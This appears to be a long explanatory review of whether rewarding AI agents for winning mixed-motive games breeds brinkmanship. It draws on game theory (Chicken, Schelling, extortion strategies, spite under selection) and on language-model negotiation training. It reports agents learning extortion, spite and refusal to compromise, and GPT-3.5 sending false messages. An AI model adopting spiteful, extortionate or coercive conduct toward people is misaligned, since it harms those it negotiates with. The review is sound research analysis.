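# Does training agents to win mixed-motive games produce brinkmanship?

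## What is brinkmanship, and what does "training to win" mean?

Brinkmanship is the tactic of deliberately raising the risk of an outcome that is bad for both sides to make the other side give way. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Unions use the same tactic when they threaten a strike that would cost their own members wages, and so do governments that threaten each other with tariffs. Artificial agents could use it too, since researchers train them by rewarding them for doing well in games, and some of those games allow threats. An agent that had learned to get its way by putting both sides at risk would be a poor choice to conduct a negotiation and a worse one to manage a crisis. Whether training to win has that effect depends on the game and on what counts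 as winning during training.

Brinkmanship needs a mixed-motive game, one in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The term "mixed-motive" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), who used it in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, for wars, strikes and negotiations, where the other player is neither quite a partner nor quite an opponent. "Mixed" describes the relationship between the players, not uncertainty about what each one wants. Machine-learning researchers define the same class of games through rewards. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) defines a game as cooperative if all agents receive an identical reward, adversarial if their objectives are directly opposed (usually with rewards that add up to zero), and mixed-motive if the rewards are neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed.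 When two players' rewards add up to zero, whatever hurts one helps the other, so neither can threaten an outcome that is bad for both.

### Chicken

Chicken is the smallest game in which this kind of standoff can occur. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can hold (stay on course) or yield (swerve). In the version below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

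| | Column yields | Column holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row holds** | 4, 1 | −6, −6 |

If the other driver yields, holding earns 4 points and yielding earns 3. If the other driver holds, yielding earns 1 and holding earns −6. So each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, and the game has two stable outcomes where one driver holds and the other yields. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither driver can gain by changing only their own choice. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields. If both yield, they earn 3 each, but this outcome is not stable because either driver could gain a point by holding.

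In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. Suppose the other driver holds with probability q. Yielding then has an average payoff of 3(1 − q) + 1q, or 3 − 2q, and holding has an average payoff of 4(1 − q) − 6q, or 4 − 10q. A player will randomise only if the two are equal, which requires q = 1/8. In this mixed equilibrium each driver holds one time in eight, they collide one time in 64, and each expects 3 − 2/8 = 2.75, a little less than the 3 each would get if both always yielded. A worse collision makes holding rarer. If the crash payoff were −98 instead of −6, each driver would hold only one time in a hundred.

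### The threat that leaves something to chance

Chicken in this form can end in disaster, but it leaves no room for brinkmanship, because each driver chooses only once and neither can raise the danger a little and wait to see what happens. To see how brinkmanship could arise, suppose the two sides already have 3 each, and one demands a concession that would leave it with 4 and its rival with 1. It threatens a collision if the rival refuses. Once the rival has refused, the side that made the threat gets −6 if it carries it out and 3 if it drops it. The rival can see this, so it has no reason to believe the threat.

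Schelling's answer was to threaten a risk of collision instead of a collision. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and its essential feature is that the threatener does not fully control the final decision. In one of his examples, two people are in a boat, and one wants the other to row. If he threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both, the other will not believe him, but if he starts rocking it so that it might tip over, the other has reason to worry. Schelling pictured the brink as a slope that steepens towards a chasm, where a climber may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the rival roped to him.

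If the rival refuses to give way and the collision then happens with probability r, its expected payoff is 3(1 − r) − 6r, or 3 − 9r. Giving way yields 1, so the rival does better to give way once r passes 2/9, or about 22%. Schelling's general formula for this threshold is 1/(1 + X), on a scale where the rival gets 1 by keeping what it has, 0 by giving way and −X in the disaster. Here X is 3.5, which gives the same 2/9.

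A smaller threat also does less harm when it fails, and Schelling expected some threats to fail because the threatener may misjudge what the rival wants or the message may not get through. In the example, a successful threat gains one point (4 instead of 3) and a collision loses nine, so threatening a certain collision is worthwhile only if the chance of the threat failing is below one in ten. Threatening a risk of collision just above 2/9 is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below about one in three. The danger can also strike before the other side has had time to comply. Schelling gives the example of a driver who speeds up to frighten an armed hitchhiker into throwing his gun out of the window, and who could be killed in a crash before the hitchhiker does so. For these reasons, the threatener should create the smallest risk that will make the rival comply.

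Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, modelled the missile crisis along these lines, as a game of Chicken played over thirteen daily steps. Each day either side may concede. If neither does, disaster strikes with a probability that starts at 1% and rises to 100% on the last day. Each side knows how much it would lose in a disaster, but not how much the other would. Players with a great deal to lose concede early, so those still in the game near the end, when the danger is greatest, are the least willing to concede. With the numbers the economists chose, the probability of disaster over the whole crisis was near 60%. They call those numbers informed guesses (President Kennedy himself put the chance of war at 20% on the day the naval blockade of Cuba began), so the result is only a rough indication. The model is more instructive about how the danger arises,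 which is that the players keep refusing to concede while the risk grows, without either of them choosing a level of risk. A learning agent could fall into the same pattern without issuing a threat.

Brinkmanship also often fails. Hwang (2025), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, gives one reason, using a model in which one side makes an offer in each round and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing for that round. A player who accepts a bad offer under pressure reveals that it gives in, and gets bad offers from then on, so it has good reason to refuse the first one. In the model, only a risk-seeking proposer tries brinkmanship. This suggests that agents who meet the same partners repeatedly might learn that the tactic does not work, whereas an agent that meets each partner once would not face this obstacle.

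### Hard bargaining, bluff, escalation and impasse

Several other behaviours look like brinkmanship. One is hard bargaining, which means asking for a lot and conceding slowly. A man who turns down three offers for his car, and is content to keep driving it, is bargaining hard. He may lose the sale because of his price, but he isn't using that risk to frighten anyone.

A bluff is a signal meant to make the other side believe something false about the sender's information or intentions. A union leader who announces a strike that the members have already voted down is bluffing. Brinkmanship, by contrast, creates a real danger. Hwang quotes Schelling's summary: "The risk is intended, but not the disaster."

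Escalation is a move to a more harmful or riskier level of conflict, whatever its motive. For example, on 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. According to Dixit and colleagues, this happened because a local commander had read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. The shot made the crisis more dangerous, but the Soviet leadership had not ordered it as a way to extract a concession.

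An impasse is a failure to agree when some agreement would leave both sides better off. For example, an employer and a union might settle after a six-week strike on terms they could have signed before it. Economists have long puzzled over why this happens, because two sides that could foresee the settlement should sign it at once and avoid the cost of the strike. A common explanation is that each side has private information and misjudges what the other will accept, so an impasse can occur without anyone making a threat.

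Risk that changes with the other side's behaviour is a better sign of brinkmanship than a count of crashes or failed deals, which cannot identify it by itself. Dixit and colleagues note that a brinkman must be able to reduce the danger quickly, because a rival who expects the danger to continue anyway gains nothing by complying. An agent is practising brinkmanship in the full sense if it raises the danger while its rival resists and lowers it when the rival gives way. An agent that holds its position whatever its rival does may just be stubborn or badly trained.

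### Training and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The result is a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A policy may include chance, such as "hold one time in eight" in Chicken. In a game the agent also needs someone to play against, so it often trains against copies of itself, which is called self-play. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a simple form of self-play with a language model. Two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers trained the model on the dialogues that scored above average. They repeated this cycle for up to ten rounds in most of the experiments. In theory, self-play is guaranteed to reach optimal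 play in certain two-player zero-sum games if the model and the computing power are large enough, but the guarantee does not extend to games in which the players also have something to gain together.

The reward in training does not have to equal the agent's payoff in the game. Liao and colleagues write it as a sum:

reward = own payoff + λ × the other player's payoff

The weight λ (lambda) can take any value from −1 to 1. At λ = 0 the agent receives an own-payoff reward, which doesn't depend on the other player's result. At λ = 1 both agents receive the total payoff, so their interests are the same. At λ = −1 each agent's reward is its lead over the other player, so the two rewards always add up to zero. This removes the shared interest from the training, even though the underlying game still has it. A win reward in the strict sense is given for finishing ahead, whatever the margin, and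 λ = −1 is a graded version of that. Neither reward depends on how well the agent did in absolute terms.

In everyday speech, "training an agent to win" can mean training it to maximise its lead over its opponent (λ = −1) or its own payoff (λ = 0). The two are easy to confuse because they are equivalent in chess. In Chicken, however, an agent trained on its own payoff has a strong reason to avoid a collision, while one trained on its lead has a much weaker reason. Intermediate weights are also possible. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for mixed-motive games, treats the balance of cooperation and competition as a continuous setting and notes that equilibrium behaviour changes qualitatively as this setting varies.

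### Deal or No Deal and Diplomacy

Much of the research uses one of two games. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) introduced the first, Deal or No Deal, in which two players negotiate over how to divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private point values for the items. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but no division gives both players 10. After talking, each player separately reports the agreed division. Each scores the value of the items it receives if the reports match, and both score zero if the reports conflict or the players give up without a deal.

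Suppose two players are dividing two books, a hat and three balls. The first player values the hat at 5 and every other item at 1. The second values the hat at 0 and every other item at 2. If the first player gets the hat and the second gets the rest, their payoffs are 5 and 10. With λ = 0, their rewards for this deal equal their payoffs. With λ = 1, each receives a reward of 15, and with λ = −1, the first player receives −5 and the second receives 5.

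Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding a European power before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, which support armies and fleets, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players negotiate in private, but their promises aren't binding. They then write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. Under the rules from Wizards of the Coast, players can agree to stop before anyone has won, and all survivors then share equally in a draw.

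Diplomacy can be zero-sum and still reward cooperation. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), which deals with the version played without messages, classes it as zero-sum but calls cooperation almost essential to victory. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) goes further and states that no player can win without help. Both descriptions are accurate because the seven players' scores can add up to a constant while any two players gain together at the expense of the other five, which gives players a reason to form alliances.

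The scoring of draws also matters. Suppose three survivors hold 16, 12 and 6 centres. Draw-size scoring gives each of them a third of a win. Sum-of-squares scoring, the other common system, divides the win in proportion to the square of each player's centre count, which gives them about 59%, 33% and 8%. If an agent expects the game to end in a draw, training under sum-of-squares scoring gives it a reason to keep taking centres from its allies that draw-size scoring does not.

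### What would count as evidence

To test whether training to win produces brinkmanship, a researcher would train several identical agents in the same game, by the same method and for the same length of time, changing only the reward. If the agents then behaved differently towards the same test partners, and still did when the researcher repeated the training, the reward would be the likely cause. Liao and colleagues came close to this design when they trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on Deal or No Deal with λ at −1, 0 and 1. But at λ = −1 so few games earned a positive score that they also kept zero-scoring games in which the players had reached a valid agreement, so the reward was not the only thing that changed.

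Comparing an agent before and after training is less informative, because training changes many things at once, including whether the agent can follow the rules. Before any training, two copies of GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement in only 6.8% of their games. The model was losing track of the conversation and inventing items that were not in the pool, but someone who looked only at the failed deals might have mistaken this for aggressive negotiation.

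Evidence is weaker still when a researcher only prompts a model, that is, instructs it in words to pursue a goal. A language model told to act as a head of state and protect its country's interests may well threaten war, but no reward for winning that game produced the threat. The model may be imitating crises in the books and news reports it learned from, or reacting to the wording of the prompt. Its behavior still matters to anyone who plans to use it in that role, but learning what a reward for winning does to an agent requires training one with that reward.

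## Why would rewarding victory remove the reason to compromise?

In Chicken, a driver yields only because a crash would be costly. A reward for beating the other driver removes that cost, since a crash hurts both equally and leaves neither ahead. With λ = −1, where each driver's reward is its lead over the other, mutual yielding earns each driver 3 − 3 = 0, and a collision earns each −6 + 6 = 0. The row player's rewards become:

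| | Column yields | Column holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 0 | −3 |
| **Row holds** | 3 | 0 |

Holding now earns more than yielding in both cases, with 3 rather than 0 against a driver who yields and 0 rather than −3 against one who holds. It therefore strictly dominates yielding, meaning it is better whatever the other driver does. Two agents that learned this game perfectly would crash every time, and each would earn the same reward as if both had always yielded. A more violent crash would not deter them, because even if each driver's payoff were −6,000, the difference between their payoffs would still be zero.

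### How much rivalry it takes

Rivalry doesn't have to be total to have this effect. If a driver's rival is going to hold, holding too lowers the driver's payoff by 7 points (from 1 to −6) and the rival's by 10 (from 4 to −6). That is worth doing if the driver values a point off the rival's payoff at more than 0.7 of a point of their own, which means λ is below −0.7. If the rival is going to yield, yielding too lowers the driver's payoff by 1 point and raises the rival's by 2, which is worth doing if λ is above 0.5.

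| Weight λ | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below −0.7 | Hold, whatever the other driver does |
| Between −0.7 and 0.5 | Do the opposite of the other driver, as in Chicken |
| Above 0.5 | Yield, whatever the other driver does |

Within the middle range the game is still Chicken, but rivalry makes collisions more likely in the mixed equilibrium, where each driver holds with probability (1 − 2λ)/(8 + 8λ). At λ = −0.5, each driver holds half the time and a quarter of encounters end in a collision, compared with one in 64 at λ = 0.

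The thresholds depend on the payoffs. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, uses a version of Chicken in which both drivers get 0 if they both yield and −10 if they crash. If only one yields, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In this game, holding course dominates when the weight on the other driver's payoff is below about −0.82, and yielding does not strictly dominate at any weight up to 1.

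A worse disaster pushes the lower threshold towards −1. Suppose the crash payoff in the original table is −D. Holding against a holder, rather than swerving, then lowers a driver's own payoff by D + 1 points and the rival's by D + 4, so the threshold is −(D + 1)/(D + 4). For a crash payoff of −98 it is about −0.97. A reward with that weight on the rival's payoff is equivalent to 97% lead over the rival and 3% own payoff, so a small weight on one's own payoff is enough to stop holding from dominating. This restores caution only in part. With 10% weight on own payoff and the same crash payoff, each driver would still hold 28% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, compared with 1% under an own-payoff reward.

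Many games record only who won, with 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. In Chicken, a driver who holds while the other yields wins, and mutual yielding is a draw, but the score for a collision depends on how the designer classifies it. If a collision counts as a draw, holding strictly dominates yielding, because it earns 1 instead of 1/2 against a driver who yields and 1/2 instead of 0 against one who holds. If a collision counts as a loss for both, holding still earns more against a driver who yields, but both moves earn 0 against one who holds, so holding dominates only weakly, meaning it is sometimes better and never worse. In that case, an agent facing a rival who will certainly hold has no reason to yield, because a defeat and a fatal crash get the same score.

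To restore Chicken, the designer has to score a collision below an ordinary defeat. If a collision scores −1, for example, each driver would hold one time in three in the mixed equilibrium. The usual scale of win, draw and loss has no score below a loss, so the designer must choose how to score a shared disaster. These results describe the game's equilibria, and testing whether learning agents reach them would require experiments that train agents with different values of λ.

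### Spite through selection

Agents rewarded only for their own payoffs can still come under pressure to win if a later step compares them and keeps the better ones. For example, a developer might train several versions, have them play one another and keep only the top scorer.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, a mutant with a different strategy cannot do better than the rest. The standard definition assumes an infinitely large population. In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) extended it to finite populations and found that stable behaviour there is "spiteful", meaning that players act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. This spite is stronger in smaller populations.

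A short calculation gives the size of the effect when agents meet in pairs. Suppose that N agents all use one policy and then one of them switches. Each of the others meets the deviator in one of its N − 1 pairings, so any damage that the deviator does to an opponent lowers the average of the rest by 1/(N − 1) of that amount. The deviator pulls ahead if the switch raises its own payoff minus 1/(N − 1) times its opponent's payoff. This is the reward formula with λ = −1/(N − 1). In the original Chicken table, the stable policies are:

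| Agents in the population | Implied λ | How often each holds | Encounters that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | always | all |
| 3 | −0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | −0.25 | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | −0.11 | 17% | 3% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 12.5% | 1.6% |

With two agents, selecting agents on their own payoff is the same as rewarding them for their lead over the other, but with ten agents most of this effect is gone. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applied Schaffer's concept to small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries, that can either accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. The preferences that survive selection lead players to reject more peaceful divisions than they would in an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

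Imitation can have a similar effect. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) models a few firms that each choose how much to produce. As the economist Schipper describes it, firms copy whichever firm did best in the previous round, though not all of them adjust every time and they sometimes make mistakes. In the long run, they all produce as much as they would if none of them could influence the price.

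Suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 10 and the price is 100 minus their total output. If each produces 30, the price is 40 and each earns 900. This is the Nash equilibrium. If one raises its output to 36, the price falls to 34, and it earns 864 while the other earns 720. The change cost the first firm 36, but it is now 144 ahead, so the other firm copies it. The process continues until each produces 45, the price equals the unit cost and neither makes a profit. Customers benefit from this, but in a game where nobody gained from the players' losses, the same process would only do harm.

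Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) showed in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that the mathematical result fails if the firms' costs differ even slightly. But when they ran experiments to check this weakness, the original prediction described the markets well.

### Partners and rivals

When the same two agents meet repeatedly, each can respond to how the other behaved before, and a reputation for holding may do an agent more harm than good. Theorists have studied this mainly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects. In the usual version, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is always better for a player in a single round, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Chicken becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when λ lies between −1 and −0.7,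 because each driver then does better by holding whatever the other does, but both would still be better off if both yielded.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated game, in which every program played every other. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that the simplest of the 14 entries was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It had the highest average score, but *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) points out that it did not beat a single opponent. Tit-for-tat cannot beat an opponent because it defects only in answer to a defection, so it finishes each match either level or one defection behind. Its total was high because it earned a great deal with other cooperative programs.

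One tournament is weak evidence for any particular strategy. Hilbe and colleagues note that the result depended on which programs took part and how Axelrod determined the winner. A more forgiving program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Tit-for-tat also does poorly when players make mistakes, since one accidental defection between two copies sets off a series of reprisals.

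The 2018 paper sorts most of the well-known strategies into two classes. A partner aims for mutual cooperation and is never the first to defect, but it punishes an opponent who exploits it. A rival makes sure that it never scores less than its opponent, whatever the opponent does, so it can never be the first to cooperate. Two rivals therefore defect against each other forever. By the same definition, two rivals playing Chicken would crash in every round.

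In simulated evolution, small populations and short games favoured rival strategies, which refuse to be beaten, while large populations and long relationships favoured partner strategies, which sustain cooperation. No strategy can be both if the players expect the game to end, but tit-for-tat is both in an endless game where the first round makes no difference. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) found others through an exhaustive search, so refusing to be beaten does not always rule out cooperation.

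### Extortion

The most sophisticated rivals are the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered. An extortioner chooses its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round so that, over a long game, the two scores must satisfy

extortioner's score − 1 = χ × (opponent's score − 1)

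where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ (chi), the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the opponent defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and 0 after mutual defection. The opponent can raise its own score only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's score three times as much. If it cooperates fully, it gets about 1.91 and the extortioner about 3.73.

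As χ grows, the opponent's best score falls towards 1, which it could get by always defecting, so it loses its reason to cooperate. This limits how much the extortioner can demand. Extortion also works only on an opponent that treats the extortioner's strategy as fixed. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that improved its own score in small steps, and in every run it ended up giving the extortioner the maximum score. An opponent that expects the extortioner to adapt can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve, though this lowers both players' scores in the meantime. Extortion is closer to brinkmanship than unconditional defection is, because the extortioner punishes resistance and relents when the opponent yields. Neural networks have also learned to extort when they could exploit the way another agent learns.

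An extortioner does badly against its own kind, because two of them end up in permanent mutual defection. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) describes a similar weakness in a related coercive strategy, which holds any opponent's score at 2. It wins every match by about 2.45 to 2 against "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move if that went well and otherwise changes it. But win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 with one another, while coercive players earn only 2 with one another. In the simulations, win-stay, lose-shift drove the coercive strategy to extinction from every starting mix.

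Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, likewise found that selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer with their settings. However, they found that when the two players come from separate populations, the slower-evolving population can learn to extort the other. In one simulation, it took over 90% of the surplus.

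Experiments with people support this, with one qualification. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than generous players, because people gave up some of their own earnings to punish extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) found that extortioners earned more than generous players in long games in which people knew they were playing a computer. Resentment may therefore restrain an artificial extortioner less than a human one.

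*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) tested the effect of rewarding victory. Pairs of students played 49 rounds for money. In some pairs, either player could earn an extra €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead of the other. Cooperation fell from 55% of moves without the bonus to 35% with it, and mutual defection rose from 24% of rounds to 45%. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did in the group without a bonus, and came out ahead only because of the bonus. The experiment isolates the effect of the scoring rule unusually well, but the players were people who understood the incentive, so it does not establish what a learning algorithm would do.

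### When total score favours cooperation

Ranking programs by total score can give the opposite order from ranking them by matches won. Suppose two copies of tit-for-tat and one program that always defects play a tournament in which each pair plays ten rounds. The copies of tit-for-tat earn 30 points each against each other and 9 each against the defector, for a total of 39 each. The defector earns 14 in each of its two matches, for a total of 28. It has the lowest total score, even though it won both of its matches and neither copy of tit-for-tat won any.

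Cooperation loses its advantage if one copy of tit-for-tat drops out, because the defector then wins 14 to 9 on total score as well. It also loses its advantage if matches last fewer than five rounds. Ranking by total score therefore favours cooperation when matches are long and the pool contains enough other agents that return it. Ranking by head-to-head wins gives no credit for a profitable draw, so it favours rivals however many partners are available.

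Even ranking agents by total score gives them some reason for spite, because lowering an opponent's score may move an agent above it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, by Caspar Oesterheld, illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can occasionally lower an opponent's score by 100 points without being detected or losing points themselves. A player who cared about rank would always have a reason to do this, unlike one who cared only about their own score.

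Oesterheld suspects that the problem is minor in ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where agents have no way to hurt others at little loss to themselves. It gets worse with fewer entrants, and with only two the contest is fully zero-sum. The same can happen in a large tournament if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other. He proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each agent would play only against the other group and be ranked only within its own, so it would never compete for rank with anyone it plays. However, each agent would meet about half as many opponents, which would make the ranking less precise.

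### Could agents come to value harm itself?

An agent that holds out because its reward favours doing so might stop if the reward changed. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton consider the possibility that competitive training could have a more lasting effect, by giving an AI system a preference for frustrating others that persists where harming them brings no advantage. Such an agent would have less reason to avoid conflict than a self-interested one, because the other side's losses would partly make up for its own.

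They describe several ways training could produce spite. If developers select agents for having the highest score in a group, an agent directly improves its chances by harming the others, and a general wish to harm could serve as a shortcut to success. Games like Chicken could also favour spite, because others give way to an agent that visibly doesn't mind a crash. Other possible sources are imitation of vengeful people and punishments that generalise badly. For example, agents in training might cooperate because any defection would bring endless retaliation. If nobody defects, the retaliation never happens, so training never corrects its harshness.

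Proposed remedies include selecting agents on absolute instead of relative performance and removing Chicken-like games from training. Macé and colleagues are not confident these would work. They do not know how much early training shapes the goals of a later, more capable system. They also want agents to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour when that is useful, and such punishment is hard to tell apart from spite by conduct alone.

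Their argument rests on theory and analogies with human evolution, not on training experiments. The calculations for Chicken support its first step, that some rewards make harmful behaviour advantageous, but are irrelevant to its second, that an agent trained this way would come to want the harm for its own sake. A researcher could test the second step by training otherwise identical agents, some on relative scores and others on absolute scores, then placing them in an unfamiliar game where hurting the other player has a downside and no benefit.

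## What happens when the same game is scored differently?

Liao and colleagues came closest to a direct test by training GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal, rewarding it for either its own payoff (λ = 0), the two players' total (λ = 1) or its lead over the other player (λ = −1). With the first two rewards, the model learned to make deals. With the third, it learned to make deals with copies of itself but almost never made one with a person. Its failure to make deals with people had a more mundane cause than the refusal to compromise that theory predicts, though the two look alike.

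### Training on the better half of the games

Each game of self-play produced two records, one from each player's side. Liao and colleagues trained the model further on every record with an above-average reward. They included each of these records whole, mistakes and all, so the method did not separate good moves from bad ones within a game.

At λ = 0 the average reward started at 0.4 points, so any deal that earned a player a single point was good enough to learn from. The untrained model reached agreement in 6.8% of games, which would have provided about 34 such deals in the first round. Their common feature was that the players had finished the game properly, which a model can learn to do without getting better at bargaining.

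The table gives the results before and after training.

| | Own payoff (λ = 0) | Total payoff (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in self-play | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Average reward with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Agreement in self-play | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Agreement with people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| False or inconsistent messages | 27% → 6% | 24% → 4% |

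The rewards at λ = 1 are larger because they count both players' points. Per player, the two kinds of training scored almost the same in self-play, at 5.8 points and about 6. Rewarding the model for its own payoff therefore did not make it refuse deals, and after ten rounds it reached deals with people more often than the model trained on the total did. One reason may be that dialogues grew longer at λ = 1 and people sometimes didn't read the long messages to the end. The score of 11.6 with people was a peak, and scores had begun to fall before the tenth round.

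The researchers counted false or inconsistent messages by having GPT-4 flag any that misstated the sender's values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted what the players had just agreed. This count includes mistakes as well as lies, so the fall from 27% to 6% doesn't measure honesty alone. It does show that a self-interested reward doesn't necessarily make a model's messages less reliable.

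The model did not become a shrewd negotiator either. In games with people at λ = 0, its scores rose over the rounds of training, but the trend disappeared when Liao and colleagues excluded games that ended without a deal. Even after training, only 49% of these games ended in a division that could not be improved for one player without hurting the other.

### Rewarding the lead

At λ = −1, a failed negotiation gives each player a reward of 0, since neither is ahead. An unequal deal gives one player less than 0, like the −5 in the earlier example, and that player would do better to walk away. An equal deal also gives both players 0, which is no better than having no deal. Two agents that understood this reward perfectly would therefore have no reason to reach an agreement.

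The trained agent's frequent failure to reach agreement with people may reflect a lack of progress in training more than the agent having learned to refuse losing deals. About 95% of its preliminary games with people ended without agreement, which seems to fit learned refusal, but the untrained model had already failed in 86.7% of its games with people at λ = 0. Agreement between copies of the agent also rose during training, whereas an agent that had learned to refuse losing deals should refuse them from a copy of itself too.

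When Liao and colleagues read the dialogues, they found that the model had learned to report the items the other player was supposed to get in its proposals, instead of the items it was claiming for itself.

In the earlier example, the first player was to get the hat and the second the books and balls. If both players are copies of the model, each claims the other's share. The claims still add up to the whole pool, so the game counts as a valid agreement. If the second player were a person, they would claim the books and balls, as agreed. The model, as first player, would claim them too, and both would score zero.

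The researchers blame the scarcity of useful games. At λ = −1 few games ended in a deal that could earn a positive reward, so a bad habit that happened to appear in those few could take over the training. The example also suggests why this reward was poor at correcting the mistake. With the same point values as before, under which the hat is worth nothing to the second player, the possible outcomes are:

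| | Payoffs | Rewards at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 5, 10 | −5, 5 |
| Inverted reports | 5, 0 | 5, −5 |

In the first round at λ = 0, both records of the correct game score above the average of 0.4, but only one record of the inverted game does, so training gives the correct habit twice as much weight. At λ = −1, exactly one record of each game has a positive reward, and training favours neither habit.

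The 95% is therefore evidence of a training failure, not of strategic toughness. It also doesn't show that a reward for being ahead is harmless, because the zero-scoring deals that Liao and colleagues added to the training set pushed the model towards agreement, which the λ = −1 reward alone would not have done. A better test would start with a model that can already play the game. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on successful games, but only for λ = 0 and λ = 1.

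The instructions varied along with the reward. The λ = 0 prompt included instructions to push back on bad suggestions, but also to make sure the partner would accept the deal. Even before training, the model made formatting and procedural errors in 14% of games with the λ = 0 instructions and 56% with the λ = 1 instructions. Wording can have a large effect on newer models too. In *VS-Bench* (2025), three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, played mixed-motive games with either selfish or cooperative instructions. Their moves and scores differed substantially between the two, without any training. Some of those instructions practically dictated the moves, such as an instruction to collect only coins of the model's own colour.

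### A win reward with newer models

GPT-3.5 was a weak player even by the standards of 2024. Without any training on the game, GPT-4 averaged 4.3 points at λ = 0, compared with 0.4 for GPT-3.5. Models from 2025 and 2026 would presumably make fewer basic mistakes, which would make the reward's effect easier to see.

In *Breaking the Impasse*, the closest recent parallel, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In one game, two players trade five kinds of resources, which they value differently, and the player who ends up with the more valuable holdings wins. A trade can benefit both players, but the reward depends only on who is ahead. Running out of turns counts as a draw, so a player does better to let the turns run out than to accept a trade that would make it lose the game.

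With standard self-play methods, the models learned the mechanics of the game, but their win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 opponent fell sharply as training went on. Over time, almost all games between copies of a model ended the same way. With these methods, a model learns from the difference between a game's reward and the average reward, so when all games end alike, the difference is zero and learning stops. Wang and colleagues call this stall in learning an impasse, but they don't mean a failed negotiation. Their measure of uniformity would be the same whether neither player accepted a losing trade or the player in one seat always won, so we can't use it to determine whether the models had stopped compromising.

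The proposed remedy gives less credit for the most common result and more for rare ones. With the smaller model, it raised the average win rate in the trading game to 32%, from 21% with the best standard method. The win rate doesn't measure how often the agents reached a deal or how much the two sides gained from it.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for its own payoff. Comparing its results with those of Wang and colleagues would not isolate the effect of λ, because the games and training methods also differ. Isolating that effect would require training the same current model on the same game at several values of λ.

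### Pong and the fruit market

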